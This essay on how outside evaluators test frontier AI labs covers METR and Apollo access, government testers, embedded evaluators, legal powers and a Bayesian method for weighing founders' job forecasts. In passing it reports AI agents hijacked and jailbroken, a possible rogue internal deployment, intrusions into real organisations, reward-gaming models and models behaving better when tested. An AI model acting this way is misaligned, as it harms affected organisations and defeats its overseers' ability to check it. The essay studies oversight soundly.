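METR (2026) found a mistake in Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR considered the survey weak evidence even without that error. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because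 nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but the argument it gave the public was poor. METR expected it to correct the public version.

In May, two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR warned of roughly that kind of trouble. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents in use inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The attack began in a test and not in everyday internal use, so METR didn't predict it exactly, but OpenAI had taken part in the study and had the warning.

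Government testers have also found flaws in AI systems. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, but the testers combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That December, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests) in every system it had tested.

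These examples show that people who didn't build a model can find serious faults in it and in what its developer has written about it. But the examples don't show that evaluators usually find what companies miss, because evaluators publish what they find, and nobody can list the problems that both missed.

### What outsiders lack

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee), which it supplemented with its own tests.

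Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

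Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why even a long test of the finished model would miss a lot. First, a model can do damage inside the company long before release. Apollo points out that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Second, the danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Third, a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual.

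Researchers can detect some failures only by comparing versions of a model. Apollo and OpenAI jointly found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor what their grader would reward over what users asked for or what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. Anyone with only the released model would have seen just the end of this trend.

Evaluators are short of people and money as well. METR's two and a half full-time staff studied a company with about 5,300 employees. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models, and METR says other developers have also provided access and tokens. Evaluating frontier models would be hard without that access and those tokens.

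A company that gives outside reviewers access voluntarily can choose which ones get it, whereas a bank can't turn away one examiner and invite another it prefers. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions.

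Companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. METR drafted its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic's safety report, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) discloses this at the top of the page and refers readers to its later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

### What independent experts believe

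Surveys can show whether people outside the companies share the founders' fears, but the results depend on who counts as an expert. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, January 2024) surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also included graduate students and people with a year of professional experience. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sought specialists in AI's risks and required two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications.

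| Survey | People | How they came to take part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | Invited as authors of recent AI papers; about 15% answered | Median chance of extinction or similar: 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Field | 111 | 1,090 invited by email, mostly authors of AI papers; 10% answered | 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
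| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | Invited, nominated by colleagues or volunteered | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of risk |

Grace and colleagues have the largest sample and the one least likely to consist of people who already worry about AI. Between 38% and 51% of their respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This is strong evidence that the fear isn't confined to people who sell AI. It is weaker evidence about how large the danger is, because AI researchers are not experts on forecasting. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.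 If researchers' forecasts differ by 69 years on two such similar questions, their estimates of the chance of extinction probably aren't precise either.

In Field's survey of AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly. Critics of the AI research community sometimes cite the survey to show that most AI experts don't know the basics of alignment, but only 33% were that unfamiliar with the alignment problem itself. And 43% were that unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory, so some of the ignorance may only show that researchers don't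 know the vocabulary of other fields.

Field found that the people least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be the ones who read about them, and the survey can't show which. The survey does give some evidence against the idea that building AI makes people afraid of it. On a scale from 1 to 5 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers answered, so these averages are imprecise. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship in Cambridge where Field was working.

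Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three. The experts judged only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. They estimated a 21.5% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual.

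A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable blow to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. They also can't simply be combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

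1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

but a single event could count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they never asked about the overall chance. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, as the researchers acknowledge.

The panel was less hopeful about prevention than Amodei, who says the right choices can make the risks very small. The experts thought that if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would fall to 12%, and none of the 24 risks would fall below 5%. Amodei may have stronger measures in mind. The panel gave the main responsibility for most risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated AI users and the public as the most exposed to harm, but much less responsible for preventing it.

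### Embedded evaluators at work

Embedded evaluators can avoid some of the limits on outside testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators.

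| Company | Evaluator | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, which METR will publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards (six people for four months) |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating (six weeks) |
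| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, but the company can remove confidential information first. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from speeding up, which is plausible, since a description of how AI accelerates research could help rivals do the same. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

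OpenAI's terms put an extra restriction on publishing what its staff tell evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

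A formal confirmation is more reliable than a rumor, and the rule protects employees from being quoted on guesses. But staff often know about a problem before the company is ready to admit it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI's program falls short of what Altman promised in September, when he said the company would do the same as Anthropic. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to.

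Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but its choice of evaluators raises a question about their independence. METR seems to come fairly close to this standard, apart from the tokens. Accenture, a consulting firm that is also one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which includes training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A firm that earns money by helping clients adopt a product has a reason to judge its maker leniently. Similarly, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

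Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent, but their powers differ from those of AI evaluators. American regulators keep teams at the largest banks year-round. By law, federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the regulator can order the bank to change what it does. Banks pay for much of this through compulsory fees, which they cannot withhold if they fall out with an examiner. Regulators keep most of the results secret, whereas AI evaluators can tell the public much more but cannot make a company act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

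### Legal powers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, includes a pledge by companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as keeping that pledge, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. If so, a company can honor the Accord while giving evaluators considerably less access than Altman had promised. Outsiders also can't easily judge the US government's oversight of AI. Semafor reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that groups from both left and right had asked it to.

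The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. It can work in stages:

1. It asks the company for documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and even to source code.
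3. It can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

A company can't decline these requests the way Anthropic declined the British institute's. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Companies could argue that this exemption covers much of the work during which the summer's break-ins happened.

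American state laws mainly require disclosure. California makes large developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger), and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue. New York's law allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. California's law doesn't let officials enter a company and test its models, so the state largely depends on developers and whistleblowers for information. Amodei's November proposal would go further by legally requiring embedded evaluators.

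### Too slow, or captured

Some people who would rather trust the developers argue, with some justification, that outside bodies can't keep up. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in mid-July came out in November, and by then the company had stronger ones. A government department would probably be slower still, and it would have to hire from the same small group of people as AI companies, which can make them rich.

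Evaluators may also come to see things as the companies do. They often share friends, training and former employers with the people they are checking. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Bank examiners can face the same risk. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to change a finding critical of Goldman before they fired her in 2012. The New York Fed denied that her firing was connected to the finding.

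But the companies are slow to check themselves too. Anthropic took about three months to notice that Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, whereas the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. Evaluators fall behind partly because developers decide how fast to develop models and how long to give evaluators. If a company had to wait for an assessment before training its next model, a slow assessment would delay the training instead of arriving too late.

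Capture is harder to rule out. METR has publicly criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports this year, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But readers can't tell whether it softened other criticisms to keep its access. Governments could reduce the pressure by assigning evaluators themselves, paying them from a levy on all developers, and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. OpenAI's protocols already include a cooling-off period.

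Inspectors also need the authority to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them in time. METR and Apollo Research couldn't force an AI company to fix a problem, even if they found it early.

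## How to weigh a founder's prediction about society

Nobody can examine the labor market of 2030 the way evaluators can test a model. People who hear a founder predict mass unemployment still have to decide how far to believe it and whether to prepare. Simple arithmetic helps with both decisions. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

### Breaking the prediction into links

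Suppose a founder predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The table lists what would have to happen for the prediction to come true and who knows about each part. New kinds of work or government payments to firms that keep staff could offset the losses.

| What has to happen | Probability | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 0.5 | Developers, outside evaluators |
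| Employers adopt it in time, if it can do the work | 0.4 | Managers, economists who study how technologies spread |
| Nothing offsets the losses, if employers do adopt it | 0.4 | Labor economists, historians, politicians |

The chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08

If the founder persuades you to raise the chance that AI can do the work to 0.8, the total rises only to about 0.13. If an economist instead persuades you that nothing will probably offset the losses, and you raise the last number from 0.4 to 0.8, the total rises to 0.16.

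Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, similarly separated predictions about AI's capability from predictions about its economic effects. They asked economists, AI professionals and superforecasters for ordinary forecasts, and then for forecasts that assumed "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. If it happened, their median forecast for American unemployment was 6% in both 2030 and 2050, compared with 5% in their ordinary forecasts, while AI policy and industry professionals expected 8% in 2050. Amodei had warned of 10 to 20% within five years. So someone who accepted the founders' claims about capability, but relied on economists for the effect on jobs, would expect much less unemployment than Amodei fears.

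Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts of unemployment in 2030 differed more because they disagreed about what a given level of AI would do than because they disagreed about which level would arrive. The first disagreement explained about 15% of the variance and the second 0.2%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. But the survey's scenarios were broad, so two economists who imagined "rapid" progress may have been picturing different capabilities. The survey also showed participants historical data, which may have kept their forecasts close to the past, and it closed in February 2026, before most of this year's advances.

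### Discounting for interest

How far a founder's word should move you depends on what he would have said if he were wrong. Bayes' rule expresses this most simply with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone would make a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose you give a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 0.25. A founder who gains from the claim would make it with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, so the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a chance of about 27%. The table compares the founder with some other speakers.

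| Speaker | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Likelihood ratio | Your belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with a stake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Expert with no stake | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Poorly informed person with no stake | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Founder speaking against his interest | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |

The 0.6 allows for honest optimism as well as lying.

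In the jobs example, raising the probability that AI can do the work from 0.5 to 0.8 means raising the odds from 1 to 4, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. A founder's unsupported claim, with a ratio of 1.5, would raise that probability only to 0.6, and the probability of the whole prediction to about 0.10. To justify the larger increase, the founder would need evidence he probably couldn't produce if he were wrong, such as an outside evaluator's report of a model doing a junior accountant's job for a month.

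Bayes' rule also applies when a founder says nothing. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that if seeing a car advertisement makes you like the car more, not seeing one should make you like it less. Otherwise you could predict which way your opinion would move before learning anything. With the founder's numbers from the table, his silence should lower your belief from 20% to about 6%. If a company that usually boasts about replacing office workers stopped, you would learn more from its silence than from another boast.

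A biased adviser who knows more can be better than a neutral one who knows little. Park and Squintani (2024) model a leader who can consult an adviser with similar aims but poor information, a more biased adviser with better or more independent information, or both. The leader faces a trade-off between the two advisers. The table shows a simple version, in which the founder's ratio of 1.5 is higher than the 1.2 of a disinterested person who knows little about AI. This is a stronger reason to listen to founders about what models can do than about wages.

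Statements against interest deserve a higher ratio because people seldom make them when they are false. The founder in the last row usually keeps quiet even if the claim is true, but he is one-tenth as likely to make it if it is false. Myers (1998) applies this idea to foreign policy, using a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert. When an adviser who nearly always favors a certain kind of policy advises against one, the leader learns something a neutral adviser's objection couldn't have shown.

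American courts can admit a statement against interest as evidence even when the person who made it doesn't testify, so they have had to decide what counts as one. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine had confessed and named someone else as its owner. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider each remark separately, since people often mix admissions with claims that help them. In 1981, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had quoted a warning that the circumstances matter too. A prisoner who admits a crime while blaming someone else may be trying to please the police.

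Each claim a founder makes needs to be judged separately by whether it serves his interests. A founder might say in one interview that AI will destroy millions of jobs, that his company's models are the best, and that a careful company should lead. Only the forecast of job losses could be against his interest, and even that is doubtful, because it could also persuade employers that his product can replace staff. A clearer example of a statement against interest would be a founder telling investors, just before a share sale, that businesses were adopting AI more slowly than he had expected.

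### Witnesses who share evidence

When three chief executives make the same prediction, the second and third add little evidence if they would probably have agreed with the first whether or not the claim was true. If their predictions were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, which would raise a belief of 20% to 46%. But suppose that once the first has spoken, each of the others would agree with a probability of 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.90 if it were false. Then all three together would raise the belief only to about 29%, compared with about 27% for one alone.

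*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which witnesses can depend on each other. They may share evidence, confer or have similar backgrounds. All three apply to AI founders, who extrapolate from many of the same public results, answer each other's essays and, in the case of Altman, Musk and Amodei, share a past at OpenAI. In experiments, people have been fairly good at allowing for shared backgrounds but have tended to miss how little a second witness adds when both rely on the same evidence. A listener may therefore notice that the founders come from the same circle and still treat three predictions based on one scaling trend as independent evidence.

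Dependence between sources sharply limits how much they can add. In Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, a group of sources with related errors is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. When all the sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, n of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. If the founders' errors had a correlation of 0.8, three founders would be worth about 1.15 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.25. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives the example of ten similar experts who provide as much information as two or three independent ones. In this formula, that takes a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

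A second founder's agreement can still add support to a prediction. Goldman describes two ways this could happen. The second founder might have his own evidence, such as a study of his own customers, or he might look for objections to the first founder's reasons that the first had missed, and find that those objections fail. The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's rule against counting dependent experts does not always hold. One possible exception is a follower who chose carefully whom to follow. A researcher who compared several companies' forecasts before joining the company with the most convincing one has shown some judgement, even if she now believes whatever its founder says.

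Pilditch and colleagues also warn that the usual Bayesian tools fail when sources talk to each other across a network, which is how people in AI companies get many of their opinions. So no formula can give the exact weight of a third founder's agreement. A listener would usually learn more from agreement by the head of a company that would profit if the forecast were wrong.

### When to act

You don't have to believe a warning to act on it. If a disaster would cost H, a precaution would prevent a share s of that harm, and the precaution costs C, then the precaution is worth taking when the probability p of the disaster satisfies

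p > C / (s × H)

Suppose mass job losses would cost a country $1 trillion, and a $10 billion program of retraining and wage insurance would prevent a quarter of that loss. The program is worth funding if the probability of mass job losses is above 10 / 250, or 4%. The original estimate of 8% is above that threshold, so the government would be right to start the program even if it gave the founder's prediction no weight.

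People who act on a promise of abundance usually give up protection they already have. A saver who hears that AI will make everyone rich might wonder whether to stop putting money into her pension. If she stops and the promise comes true, she gains a little from having spent more in the meantime, say 1 point. If it doesn't come true, she is poor in old age and loses 9 points. She should stop saving only if the chance of abundance is above 9 / (1 + 9), or 90%. If a founder's prediction raises her estimate of that chance from 20% to 27%, she should still keep saving.

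The difference comes from the costs, and different costs can reverse it. If stopping AI development would prevent all of the job losses but cost $500 billion in lost growth, the threshold would be 50%, and an 8% risk to jobs wouldn't justify stopping. Someone who wanted to stop AI would need other reasons, such as the risk of a much larger catastrophe. A promised benefit can also justify a small expense. If there is a fair chance that AI will soon design many useful drugs, it may be worth paying now for more places to test them.

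Karger and colleagues similarly call the 14% chance that economists give to rapid progress "far from negligible" for policy. Some precautions are worth taking even if AI progress is not rapid. About 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers displaced by automation. Without assuming rapid progress, their median forecast was that retraining would raise the share of people in the labor force by half a percentage point by 2030.

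### How far to trust the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are made up. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. They also worry that people will multiply a doubtful probability by an enormous loss, which makes almost any precaution seem worthwhile.

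They think a government needs better reasons than this before it restricts what people can do, and they prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That is a good standard for choosing among precautions that impose little burden. But as a reader replied under the essay, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting economic effects is more practical, but the numbers in the jobs example are still rough. Cautious inputs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give about 1%, while bold ones of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 give about 39%. The retraining program is worthwhile at most of these values but not at the lowest. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Bates uses a range for each step in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* instead of a single figure, and argues that averages mislead when the ranges are very wide. Someone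 who has to decide today still needs an average to compare with the threshold, but if waiting would do little harm, a wide range is a reason to find out more first.

There are too many reference classes for AGI, meaning sets of similar past cases from which to take a starting probability, although founders and their critics both say there are none because nothing like AGI has happened before. Freitas Groff (2023) found that different reference classes gave starting estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Breaking a prediction about jobs into parts reduces this problem. Human-level AI has no precedent, but employers have adopted new machines many times, and economists have studied how long adoption took and what happened to the workers. These precedents would be a poor guide, however, to an AI that could also do any new job the economy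 created.

That possibility also shows why the links aren't independent. Whatever makes AI good enough to replace a junior analyst probably also makes it easier to install and harder to compete with. The table allows for this by giving the chance of adoption only if AI can do the work, but people often forget to revise the later numbers when they change an earlier one. Suppose the founder's evidence is that AI will work like a remote employee who needs no special software. You might then raise the chance of adoption to 0.6 and the chance that nothing offsets the losses to 0.5. The total would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, nearly twice the 0.13 from changing only the first number.

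Yudkowsky thinks that long chains of this kind usually give answers that are too low, a mistake he calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning at about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets had him at 74%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky blames three habits: people don't raise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid very high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate. He had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that he had allowed for the earlier stages, and asked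 for more evidence before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament used the method all the time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced the same problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asked whether people will be able to build AI that plans and understands power, whether they will have strong reasons to, whether safe versions will be much harder to make than tempting but dangerous ones, whether some of these systems will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage, whether humanity will then permanently lose control, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. For 2070, he got

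0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

and later raised the total to more than 10%. High and low inputs gave anything from about 1% to 40%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave at least 77% and thought even that was probably too low, partly because of the multi-stage problem. The breakdown didn't make the two men agree, but it helped them find a reason for the gap: Soares would have given much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

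Carlsmith accepts that long chains of steps can mislead but points out that using very few can hide how much has to go right. People are prone to that error. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) describes at least 40 years of studies in which people judged two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. For some events, 80% or more of the answers contained this mistake. A vivid story in which AI improves, replaces junior staff and empties offices can easily sound more likely than its least likely part.

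Three links are probably few enough to limit Yudkowsky's problem, but the jobs estimate should also include other routes to job losses. For example, the founder's forecast may persuade employers that AI will soon do entry-level work. They may then stop hiring graduates before AI can do that work, and many of the jobs could disappear even if the forecast about AI was wrong.
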